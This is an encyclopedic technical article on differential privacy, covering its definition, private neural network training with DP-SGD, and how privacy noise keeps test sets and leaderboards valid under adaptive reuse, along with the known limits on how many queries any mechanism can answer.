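# Differential privacy applied to AI alignment problems

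## What does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one piece of its input. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006; journal version 2017) defined it for statistical databases, so that a hospital or census office could publish facts about a population without exposing the people in the data. Researchers have since used it, or proposed using it, for problems in and around AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. They aim to keep a test set valid after many uses, certify that a model has forgotten some of its training data, limit what a model learns from the feedback and monitoring around it, and define what would have happened had an agent acted otherwise. Some of these uses have proved theorems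 and working algorithms, while one is a forum proposal that its author withdrew.

Totals over a large group can reveal information about one person in it. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) gives the example of a Mr. X, whom an analyst knows to be in a medical database. The analyst asks how many people in the database carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X carry it. The difference between the two answers shows whether Mr. X carries the trait. Refusing suspicious questions does not solve this, since a refusal can itself reveal information. Under differential privacy, the data holder instead adds enough randomness to every answer that the presence or absence of Mr. X barely changes the probability of any result.

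Differential privacy protects a person's own record, but it does not prevent others from learning anything about that person. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker in it.

### The definition

Take a randomised algorithm $M$ and two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$, meaning datasets that differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

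$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The inequality means that changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The two datasets can be swapped, so the inequality also limits how far the probability can fall. The probabilities come from the algorithm's randomness and involve no assumption about the data, and the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. When δ = 0, the output does not depend on the data at ε = 0, while one record can make an outcome about 10.5% more likely at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10.

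Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, satisfies the definition. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a group has done something embarrassing. Each respondent uses a private random device to give the true yes-or-no answer with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, these probabilities are about 73% and 27%. Alice is therefore 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.72 times as likely to report "yes" if her true answer is yes as she is if it is no. This ratio is $e^{1}$, so the scheme has ε = 1 and δ = 0. If Alice reports "yes", an observer who had thought there was a 10% chance that she did it should raise that estimate to about 23%, so she can still plausibly deny it.

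The researcher can still estimate the total. If 300 of 1,000 people have done the thing, about 408 will report yes. The researcher knows that 27% of answers are flipped and can correct for this: (408 − 269)/(0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 300, with a typical error of about 30 people.

The allowance δ covers rare outcomes for which the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ fails. It must be tiny because the definition permits severe privacy failures within it. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, meets the inequality with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 1/100,000, it exposes ten people per release on average. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a survey of private machine learning, therefore repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. They add that the common algorithms with a nonzero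 δ do not fail in this all-or-nothing way. For those algorithms, δ represents a gradual weakening of the bound.

### What an observer can infer

It is easier to judge ε as a limit on a guessing game. An observer sees the output and has to decide whether a particular record was in the data. The true-positive rate is how often the observer says "present" when the record is there; the false-positive rate is how often the observer says so when it is not. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when no method of guessing, on any pair of neighbouring datasets, can beat a fixed trade-off between the two kinds of error. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent $\varepsilon$*, write the trade-off as a ceiling on the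 true-positive rate at a given false-positive rate α:

$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;\min\{\,1,\;\; e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\delta,\;\; 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\alpha-\delta)\,\}.$$

With δ = 0 the ceiling works out as follows.

| ε | at 1% false positives | at 5% | at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 5.5% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 36.9% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

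At ε = 1, when a record is present, an observer who accepts 1% false alarms will detect it less than 3% of the time. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing. The limit applies even to an observer who has unlimited computing power and already knows every other record, so real attackers will often detect records much less often than it allows.

A single reported pair (ε, δ) can also make an algorithm look less private than it is. Most algorithms satisfy a whole curve of pairs, with a smaller δ at a larger ε, and reporting only one leaves out much of the information. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, describe a training run whose full curve caps an attack's true-positive rate at 61% when the false-positive rate is 10%. The cap calculated from the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone is 99.95%. They also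 show that an algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so values of ε at different δ can't be compared directly.

The 2020 US Census is the best-known case. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its redistricting data, which alarmed some readers. Terada and colleagues took the guarantee from which the Bureau had derived that pair and calculated which pure ε (with δ = 0) would give the same ceiling on the true-positive rate. They found an ε of about 4.25 at 1% false positives, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. The protection is therefore much better than 19.61 suggests, but still not strong. An ε of 4.25 allows a true-positive rate of about 70% at 1% false positives, and 2.94 allows about 95% at 5%.

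### Sensitivity and noise

Most private algorithms do an ordinary calculation and add noise to the result. The amount of noise depends on the calculation's sensitivity, which is the most the result can change when one record changes. A count of people has sensitivity 1. A sum of salaries has no finite sensitivity, because one new salary could be any size. The analyst can make it finite by capping each salary at some maximum. Many private algorithms need this capping, also called clipping, but it distorts the result if the cap is too low.

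The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution whose density falls off as $e^{-|y|/b}$, with $b$ equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. This gives ε-differential privacy because changing a record shifts the centre of the distribution by at most the sensitivity, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For a count at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, however many people are in the data. Randomised response, at the same ε, gave an error of about 30 on a group of 1,000. The Laplace mechanism is more accurate, but it requires trusting somebody to hold the true answers and add the noise centrally. In the randomised response survey, which is an instance of "local" differential privacy, the researcher never sees the true answers.

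Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve, needs a nonzero δ. The ratio between two bell curves with different centres grows without limit in the tails, so no finite ε covers every outcome. For ε below 1, a standard formula sets the standard deviation at $\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, where Δ is the sensitivity. For a single count at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 10.6, compared with 2.8 for Laplace noise. But Gaussian noise can be much smaller than Laplace noise when the output is a long list of numbers. If one record can change each of 10,000 numbers by 1, the Laplace mechanism adds up the changes to get a sensitivity of 10,000, while the Gaussian mechanism uses the straight-line distance, which is only 100. The standard deviation of the noise on each number is then about 1,060 instead of 28,000. The gradients that train a neural network are lists of this kind, often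 far longer.

Better proofs also improve accuracy, because they show that less noise is enough for the same guarantee. In an example about average salaries in ICLR Blogposts' *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training*, a simple formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 1,051, while a numerical calculation for the same guarantee gives 806.

### Composition, post-processing and group privacy

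Three rules allow people to build large private systems out of small private parts.

Composition says what happens when several private computations use the same data. In the basic version the parameters add up, so k computations at (ε, δ) are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private. This holds even if an adversary chooses each computation after seeing the results of the earlier ones. Kairouz and colleagues note that nobody can improve the sum of the ε's without giving way on δ, but a little extra δ buys a lot. The advanced composition theorem, for an extra allowance δ′, gives a total of

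$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

For 10,000 computations at ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives ε = 100, which is worthless. The theorem gives about 6.3 with δ′ = 10⁻⁶. When ε is small the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of computations. (Computations on separate parts of the data, with no record in common, do not add up at all: the total is that of the weakest one.)

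Post-processing a differentially private output can't weaken the guarantee, as long as the calculation doesn't use the original data again. For example, an office that publishes a noisy count of −3 can round it up to 0 without weakening the guarantee. Similarly, if a training procedure satisfies ε = 1, the finished model still satisfies ε = 1 however many questions users ask it. If someone uses the original records again, the post-processing rule no longer applies, and the combined guarantee follows from the rules for composition.

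Group privacy extends the guarantee from one record to several. Two datasets that differ in k records are k single-record changes apart, and each change loosens the bound by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so ε becomes kε. If ε = 0.1 for one record, then ε = 1 for a group of ten. The guarantee weakens quickly at the values of ε common in machine learning, and δ grows even faster than ε. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for single examples, where each user may contribute up to 20 examples. For a whole user, the guarantee becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

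### Training a neural network: DP-SGD

Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient (the direction in which to move the parameters so as to reduce the error on those examples) and moves a little way along it. Adding noise to the finished parameters would be the obvious way to make this private. It works badly, because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the end result of training, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore limit each example's influence at every step. Their algorithm, now the standard one, is DP-SGD, for differentially private stochastic gradient descent:

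1. Pick a random batch, including each of the N examples independently with probability q. The expected batch size is L = qN.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. A gradient shorter than C stays as it is; a longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by L.
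5. Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.
6. Update a running account of the privacy spent, and stop when the budget runs out.

With 50,000 training examples, a sampling rate of q = 0.01, a clipping norm of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of σ = 4, a batch holds about 500 examples. No single example can move the average gradient by more than 1/500 = 0.002, while the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 4/500 = 0.008. Ordinary training often clips gradients too, for numerical stability, but it clips the batch average, which doesn't limit each example's contribution separately.

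The accounting in step 6 made the method practical. Random sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee because an example left out of a batch has no effect on that step. Tracking the exact distribution of the noise strengthens it further. Abadi and colleagues work with the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. They bound a series of its moments (statistics that describe the shape of its distribution), add these bounds up over the steps, and convert to ε and δ only at the end. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, so that training uses each example about 100 times, this method gives a bound of ε ≈ 1.26. The best general composition theorem of the time gave 9.34 for the same run.

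The analysis treats the noisy gradients from every training step as the output, so the guarantee holds against someone who sees every intermediate version of the parameters, and even against someone who controls all the other training examples. Differentially private training makes the model less accurate, and more so on some kinds of data than others. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, an introduction for practitioners, gives the example of medical data, where a model that may not depend on any one patient has trouble learning about conditions that only a few patients have.

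### A stability condition on algorithms

The inequality compares an algorithm's behaviour on two inputs that are close together and requires the two output distributions to be close as well. It does not refer to people or secrets. Dwork and colleagues describe it as a Lipschitz condition, which means that the output can change at most in proportion to the change in the input. One can choose what "close together" means to suit the problem. Their example beyond personal data is a network of connections, where an analyst may want to learn about the network as a whole without revealing any single link.

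Differential privacy is an unusually strict kind of stability. A model can generalize, meaning that on average it performs about as well on new data as on its training data, and in that sense depend little on its particular training set. The same model can still reproduce one odd training example word for word, so generalization does not imply differential privacy. Differential privacy does imply generalization, which is why privacy noise can be used to protect test sets.

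The bound on probabilities also limits the expected consequences of changing one record. However someone assigns nonnegative values to the possible outputs, the change can raise the expected value by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ (for δ = 0). Dwork and colleagues credit this reading to Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar, who used it in game theory. At ε = 0.1, a person who lies about their own record can improve their expected result by at most 10.5%, so they have little reason to lie. In this use, the inequality limits manipulation instead of leakage. Some researchers also read it as a causal statement, because it compares the world with a record to the world without it.

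The guarantee is weak for patterns shared by many records. By group privacy, the bound for a pattern common to a thousand records is 1,000ε, which is too loose to be useful for any ordinary ε. This is intended, because if ε were far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, even two datasets with no record in common would give nearly the same output, and almost nothing could be learned from the data. A differentially private algorithm can therefore still learn whatever most of its data have in common, including harmful patterns.

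### Four questions for any reuse

Someone who uses the definition of differential privacy for a new purpose has to specify what counts as a record, who observes the output, how large ε is, and which assumptions the proof needs.

The guarantee protects whatever is defined as a record, which may be a training example, everything one user contributed, a single label or a passage of text. The factor of 20 in the group-privacy example shows how much this choice matters. Text often has no natural unit, since facts about one person can appear in many people's messages. The guarantee also depends on whether records are removed or replaced. In a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, removing a record changes the total by at most 1 and replacing it can change the total by 2, so the same ε means roughly twice as much protection under the "replace" rule. But *A glossary of differential privacy terms* (desfontain.es)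 points out that this rule lets anyone publish the exact number of records without noise. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), an interview study, one expert said that specialists know the unit of privacy matters but that the documentation of real systems tends to overlook it.

The guarantee protects only against observers who see results after noise has been added. Ponomareva and colleagues list the places where an adversary might look, from the raw data through individual gradients and intermediate models to the final parameters and the model's answers. Noise added at one of these points also protects everything computed only from the noisy result, a property called post-processing. It doesn't protect against an engineer who can see earlier stages, such as the raw training data or the gradients before step 4 of DP-SGD.

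Analysts who publish simple statistics usually keep ε below 1, while machine learning practitioners often accept values up to 10. The table above shows that values in the upper part of that range exclude little if ε is all one knows. Comparing two values of ε also requires knowing the δ, unit and neighbour rule for each. *Setting $\varepsilon$ is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points to a growing literature that compares these worst-case figures with the success of known attacks. Such comparisons help to interpret ε, but a better attack may succeed where known ones fail.

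The proof holds only for the procedure it describes. For DP-SGD, it assumes independent random sampling of each batch, but many implementations shuffle the data and work through it in order. It does not cover a tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) built from the same private data, or settings chosen after trial runs on those data. Even the clipping length C can leak information. The ICLR tutorial sets it to 30 after looking at gradient lengths in a run without privacy, and warns that a proper guarantee would have to account for that look. The proof also cannot rule out errors in the code. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, issued guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy, partly because vendors had no common standard for what they offered.

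## Why does privacy noise let a test set be reused?

Developers usually judge a model on a holdout set, or test set, which is data kept out of its training. The score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new data as long as nobody uses earlier scores to decide what to test next. People often do use them this way, for example when they tune settings or try to climb a competition leaderboard. This practice, called adaptive data analysis, can lead to adaptive overfitting, where a model fits the accidents of the test set but does no better on other data. Differential privacy limits adaptive overfitting because noise that hides any single test item also hides those accidents. Here the protected record is one test item, and the observer is the developer who reads the scores.

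### How random guesses can score 65%

Take a test set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so that no model can expect to get more than half of any new questions right. A participant submits 250 random lists of answers and learns the exact score of each. The participant then reverses every list that scored below half, and combines the 250 lists by taking the majority vote on each question. The combined list scores about 65% on the test set:

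1. A random list gets 500 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of √1000/2 ≈ 15.8 answers, or 1.58 percentage points.
2. After the reversals, each list scores one half plus the size of its deviation, whichever direction that deviation had. For a bell curve the average size is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations, or 1.26 points, so the lists now score 51.26% on average.
3. On any one question, each of the 250 votes is therefore right with probability 0.5126, independently of the others. The expected number of right votes is 128.15, with a standard deviation of √250/2 ≈ 7.9.
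4. The majority is right if more than 125 votes are. That threshold lies 0.40 standard deviations below the expected number, so it happens about 65.5% of the time.

For k lists and n questions, the score is Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. When k is much smaller than n, this is close to ½ + (1/π)√(k/n). The participant scores 79% with 1,000 lists and 94% with 4,000, without knowing anything about the questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives a short program for this majority attack and proves that the bias grows in proportion to √(k/n).

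Multiple testing alone does much less damage. If the participant had fixed the 250 lists in advance and reported only the best, the score would be around 54% or 55%. Standard statistics can handle that case. With 95% confidence, all 250 scores lie within 6.8 points of the truth, and this margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of lists. The larger error comes from the 251st list, which depends on the earlier answers, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause it.

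Suppose the organiser adds Gaussian noise to each reported score, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, three times the chance variation in a random list's score. The participant now often misjudges which lists to reverse, so the average advantage per list falls by a factor of √10 and the majority vote scores 55%. In simulations, Hardt found that noise of this size mostly neutralises the attack.

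### The transfer theorem

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) proved a result, known as the transfer theorem, that covers every strategy an analyst might use. It concerns statistical queries, in which the analyst assigns each item a number between 0 and 1 (for instance, 1 if a model gets the item right) and wants the average over the whole population of possible items. If a differentially private mechanism's answers are close to the averages on the sample, then with high probability they are also close to the averages in the population.

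The analyst sees the test set only through differentially private answers, so by the post-processing rule the next query is also the output of a differentially private algorithm, however the analyst chose it. It is therefore enough to study one private algorithm that reads the test set and outputs a query.

If one item in the test set were swapped for a fresh item before the algorithm ran, differential privacy guarantees that the probability of each possible query would change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With the swap, the original item has no part in choosing the query, so the query's expected value on it is the population average. Without the swap, the expected value is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as large. Since queries take values up to 1, the expected gap between the test set and the population is at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, which is about ε when ε is small. Jung,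 Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, describe this observation as folklore and credit it to Frank McSherry.

A bound on the average gap does not protect someone who asks thousands of queries, since a few answers could still be far off. The later proofs differ in how they get from the average to a bound that holds with high probability for all queries at once. Dwork and colleagues calculated higher moments of the error. Bassily and colleagues (2016) got a better rate by imagining a monitor that watches the whole exchange and picks out the query with the largest error. The monitor's choice is also private, so even that query's answer cannot be far off. Their theorem requires a very small ε, however. In the version given in *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), an error of at most α requires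 ε = α/64, or about 0.0016 for an error of 10 points.

Jung and colleagues found a simpler proof with better constants. Imagine that, once the mechanism has given all its answers, someone redraws the test set from its posterior distribution, meaning the distribution of test sets that could have led to those answers. The redrawn set and the answers have the same joint distribution as the original set and the answers, so the answers must be accurate on the redrawn set too. The mechanism gave its answers before the redraw, so it can achieve this only if they are close to the posterior averages. Differential privacy keeps the posterior averages close to the population averages, because the answers reveal little about any item. If the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private and its answers are all within α of the sample averages except with probability β, then for any positive c and d

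$$\Pr\big[\text{some answer is off by more than } \alpha+(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+c+2d\big]\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{c}+\frac{\delta}{d}.$$

The guarantee is worst-case, and on small test sets it is too weak to be useful. In the 1,000-question example, adding noise of 4.7 points to each of 250 scores gives ε ≈ 1.75 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The term $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ is then about 4.8, although scores lie between 0 and 1. The noise does stop the majority attack, but the theorem does not prove that it stops every other attack.

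### Exact and noisy answers compared

With exact answers, the error after k adaptive queries on n items can reach about √(k/n), as in the majority attack. Using a fresh part of the data for each query gives nearly the same error, because each part has only n/k items.

With noise, the error grows more slowly. By the composition rule, k answers under a total privacy budget of ε need noise of about √k/(nε) each. The transfer theorem requires ε to be about as small as α, the error the analyst will accept. Setting the noise equal to α as well gives n ≈ √k/α², or an error of about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. Dwork and colleagues' original theorem needed somewhat more data, and Bassily and colleagues reduced the requirement to this rate. Jung and colleagues improved the constants but not the rate.

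In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues improved the rate itself. In *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, they proved that about √k/α + 1/α² items are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, and checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Their approach uses the fact that an answer must be close to the population average but not necessarily to the plain average of the test set. The mechanism divides the items into a chain of blocks. It answers each query with a weighted average of the first block's items, and uses each later block to privately check the one before it. If the answers from two neighbouring blocks differ by more than a small margin, the mechanism adjusts their weights and starts checking again. The last block keeps equal weights and serves as a fixed reference. Corrections become rarer along the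 chain, so the later blocks can have much stronger privacy without needing more items.

The table gives the approximate error for a test set of 10,000 items. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it only shows how the errors grow. An entry of 1 means no useful accuracy is left.

| Adaptive queries | Exact answers | Noise on every answer | Chain of blocks (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
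| 10,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The constants matter a great deal in practice. Suppose an analyst wants 95% confidence that every answer is within 10 points of the truth. For 1,000 adaptive queries, the bound of Jung and colleagues for plain Gaussian noise requires about 270,000 items, while using fresh items for each query requires about 530,000. For 250 queries, noise requires more items than fresh data does, about 130,000 compared with 115,000. Jung and colleagues concede that the earlier theory had little influence on practice, because its guarantees were better than those from simply splitting the data only on enormous datasets.

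Knowing how the analyst chooses queries can also reduce the number of test items needed. If the queries come in r rounds, and no query depends on answers from its own round, the method of Dwork and colleagues needs only about r·log k/α² items. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) therefore proposes finding an upper limit on r from the analysis code before it runs, and using that limit to choose the mechanism and its noise.

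### Thresholdout

Many queries do not need noise at all. If a model scores about the same on the training set and on the holdout set, the analyst only has to learn that the two agree. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, built an algorithm called Thresholdout on this idea. The analyst has full access to the training set and can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm, which starts with a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B:

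1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T to get a noisy threshold.
2. When a query arrives, stop if the budget has run out. Otherwise compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. Draw new Laplace noise of scale 4σ, and check whether the gap between the two averages exceeds the noisy threshold plus this noise.
4. If it does not, return the training average.
5. If it does, return the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by one, and draw a new noisy threshold.

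The noise in step 3 makes it hard to locate the gap exactly. With the sparse vector technique, the privacy loss depends only on how often the gap exceeds the threshold. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size n of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit stays below roughly n². With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the truth until the analyst has asked B queries whose training average is off by more than τ/2.

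The holdout set must be very large for the proof to hold. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the proof's formulas require about 17 million items. According to the paper, the proof's parameter values are not meant for direct use, and the paper's experiment used more lenient ones.

In that experiment, the analyst had 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items. Each item had 10,000 attributes drawn from a bell curve and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst measured how each attribute correlated with the label. An attribute qualified if its correlation had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The classifier took a vote among the qualifying attributes with the largest training correlations.

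With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout set, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both the training and holdout sets, averaged over 100 runs. About 5% of useless attributes, or 500 of the 10,000, pass the filter by chance. Their correlations on the holdout set average about 1.5 standard deviations, which gives 63% by the calculation used for the majority attack. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also use the same data to select the attributes and judge the result.

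When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, with T = 0.04 and Gaussian noise, there was essentially no overfitting to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. These results show that Thresholdout works against one common way of overfitting, at settings the proof does not cover.

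### Counting bits instead of adding noise

Limiting the feedback an analyst receives can also keep a test set valid, without privacy. The same paper by Dwork and colleagues gives a bound based on description length. If the analyst follows a fixed strategy and has received only b bits of feedback, at most $2^b$ different next queries are possible. Suppose each of these queries, if fixed in advance, would have at most a small probability p of being badly wrong on the test set. Then the chance that the query the analyst actually chooses is badly wrong is at most $2^b p$.

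On 1,000 items, 10 bits of feedback allow 1,024 possible next queries, and the bound puts the chosen query's result within 7.3 points of its true value with 95% confidence. The majority attack uses 250 exact scores, which contain about 2,500 bits, and the bound is useless for that much feedback. A second algorithm in the paper, SparseValidate, relies on the fact that rare events take few bits to describe. The analyst asks yes-or-no questions about the holdout set, such as whether a model fails a check there, and may get at most B "yes" answers. For m questions, there are at most about $m^B$ possible sequences of answers, far fewer than the $2^m$ possible without that limit.

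SparseValidate adds no noise and is not differentially private. A short output can preserve validity and still expose a record, because one bit is enough to tell the analyst whether a particular person is in the holdout set. Conversely, a differentially private output can be any length.

Dwork and colleagues unified the two methods with a quantity called max-information. An algorithm has max-information of at most k bits if no output can make any dataset more than $2^k$ times as probable as it was before. An event that would have probability p if the output were independent of the data then has probability at most $2^k p$. An approximate version allows an extra failure probability β. A short output has low approximate max-information, and so does an ε-differentially private algorithm with δ = 0. If the n items are independent, the bound for such an algorithm is

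$$\log_2 e\cdot\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\beta)}{2}}\right).$$

With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 4.6 bits. An error with a one-in-a-million chance on fresh data then has a chance of at most about 25 in a million. If the items may be dependent, the bound rises to 144 bits, which is too weak to be useful here. Max-information adds up over successive steps, so an analyst can use private algorithms for some steps and short outputs for others and still have one guarantee for the whole analysis.

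### The Ladder and its repair

Competition organisers don't need an accurate score for every submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, required only that the leaderboard's top score stay close to the true score of the best submission so far. They call the largest gap between the two the leaderboard error. If a new submission beats the best score released so far by more than a fixed step η, their algorithm, the Ladder, releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

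The Ladder has no randomness, so it is not differentially private, and its error bound comes from counting the bits needed to describe its feedback. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of η there can be at most about 1/η improvements. Listing when they happened and what the new scores were takes about 1/η bits, ignoring logarithms. With n test items, this leads to an error of about √(1/(ηn)), and the step adds an error of η. The two errors are equal when both are about $n^{-1/3}$, which is then also the approximate size of the leaderboard error. This error depends on the number of submissions only logarithmically. On a test set of 1,000 items, the step would be around 10 points. Random lists almost never beat the first one by that much, so the majority attack gets no feedback.

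The proved guarantee is again much weaker than this suggests. For 250 submissions, Blum and Hardt's bound allows an error of about 34 points on 1,000 items and 7 points on 100,000. It also assumes that each participant has one account. If one participant has M accounts, the number of items needed for an error of α grows in proportion to M, to about M/α³, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

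Hardt later showed how an attacker can make the Ladder keep releasing new scores. If the attacker already knows the answers to some easy test questions, they can deliberately get these wrong at first and correct a few more in each submission. Each score then beats the previous best by more than the step, so the Ladder releases it, and the attacker can use the released scores to learn how well random guesses do on the remaining questions. Hardt also proved that no algorithm can have a leaderboard error much below $n^{-1/3}$ if the scores it releases are always very close to the true scores on the test set. Adding a small amount of noise to the Ladder's scores would not avoid this limit.

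His repair, the Shaky Ladder, adds Laplace noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to every score it releases. The proof uses the sparse vector technique and the transfer theorem of Bassily and colleagues. If each release has privacy parameter ε, the noise and the step are about 1/(εn). There can then be at most about εn improvements, so composition gives a total privacy parameter of about ε√(εn). Setting this equal to the step gives ε ≈ $n^{-3/5}$ and a leaderboard error of about $n^{-2/5}$. For a million items, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 0.4 points instead of the Ladder's 1 point, so privacy noise gives a better guarantee here than counting bits. Hardt measured the effect of the noise in simulations of the plain majority attack, without the deliberate mistakes.

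No leaderboard can have an error below about $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even when the participants fix all $k$ submissions in advance. Hardt saw a major obstacle to reducing the error below $n^{-2/5}$, because doing so would also improve the best known method for answering general adaptive queries. Gribelyuk and colleagues have now improved on that method. Their mechanism scores every submission accurately, including the best one, so it gives a leaderboard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for up to about $n$ submissions. For far more submissions, the Shaky Ladder still has the better guarantee.

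### How many queries can any mechanism answer?

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that noise cannot make a test set reusable indefinitely. Steinke and Ullman (2015) sharpened this result by showing that, if secure encryption exists, no computationally efficient mechanism can use a test set of n items to accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries. Adding noise already allows about n² queries, so this limit cannot be much lower.

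Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, explain why the attack uses encryption. The attacker chooses the population and gives each item a secret key. To ask a query, the attacker encrypts the query's value on each item with that item's key. The mechanism has only the keys for the n items in its sample, so it can read the query's values on those items but learns nothing about the values on others. It therefore has to base its answers on the sample, and the answers gradually reveal which items the sample contains. The attacker then asks a query that treats those items differently from all the others, and the mechanism answers it incorrectly.

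Cohen and colleagues report a result by Nissim and others that the limit is still about n² when one party chooses the population and another, who shares no secrets with the first, asks the queries. This is closer to the situation of an ordinary developer, who does not choose the population and has no secret keys.

Small domains, where few different items are possible, are an exception. If |X| is the number of possible items, some mechanisms can answer about exp(n/√(log |X|)) queries. Their running time grows with |X|, which doubles with every yes-or-no attribute. With 100 such attributes there are about 10³⁰ possible items, so the exception is of little use for tests made of text or images. If the domain is unrestricted, a mechanism cannot answer more than n² queries, even with unlimited computing power.

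Recent work has left the n² limit in place and settled several questions around it:

- Gribelyuk and colleagues closed most of the gap in how the required data depend on accuracy. The lower bounds of Hardt and Ullman and of Steinke and Ullman, together with the cost of answering even one query, require about √k/α + 1/α² items, and the new mechanism matches this up to logarithmic factors. At a fixed accuracy it still runs out at about n² queries.
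- Lyu and Talwar (2025) proved that the exponential number of queries for small domains is also the most that any mechanism can answer. *Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction* (2026) lists the conditions of their theorem, among them an error below 0.1 and an attack that succeeds with some constant probability, which the theorem does not specify.
- Cohen and colleagues proved, with a proof they obtained using ChatGPT, that a mechanism without randomness fails after about n·log n queries if the attacker has unlimited computing power. With b random bits, it fails after about n·log n + b. Against attackers with limited computing power, a mechanism can extract a few random bits from the sample and stretch them with a pseudorandom generator, and it then reaches about n² queries again.

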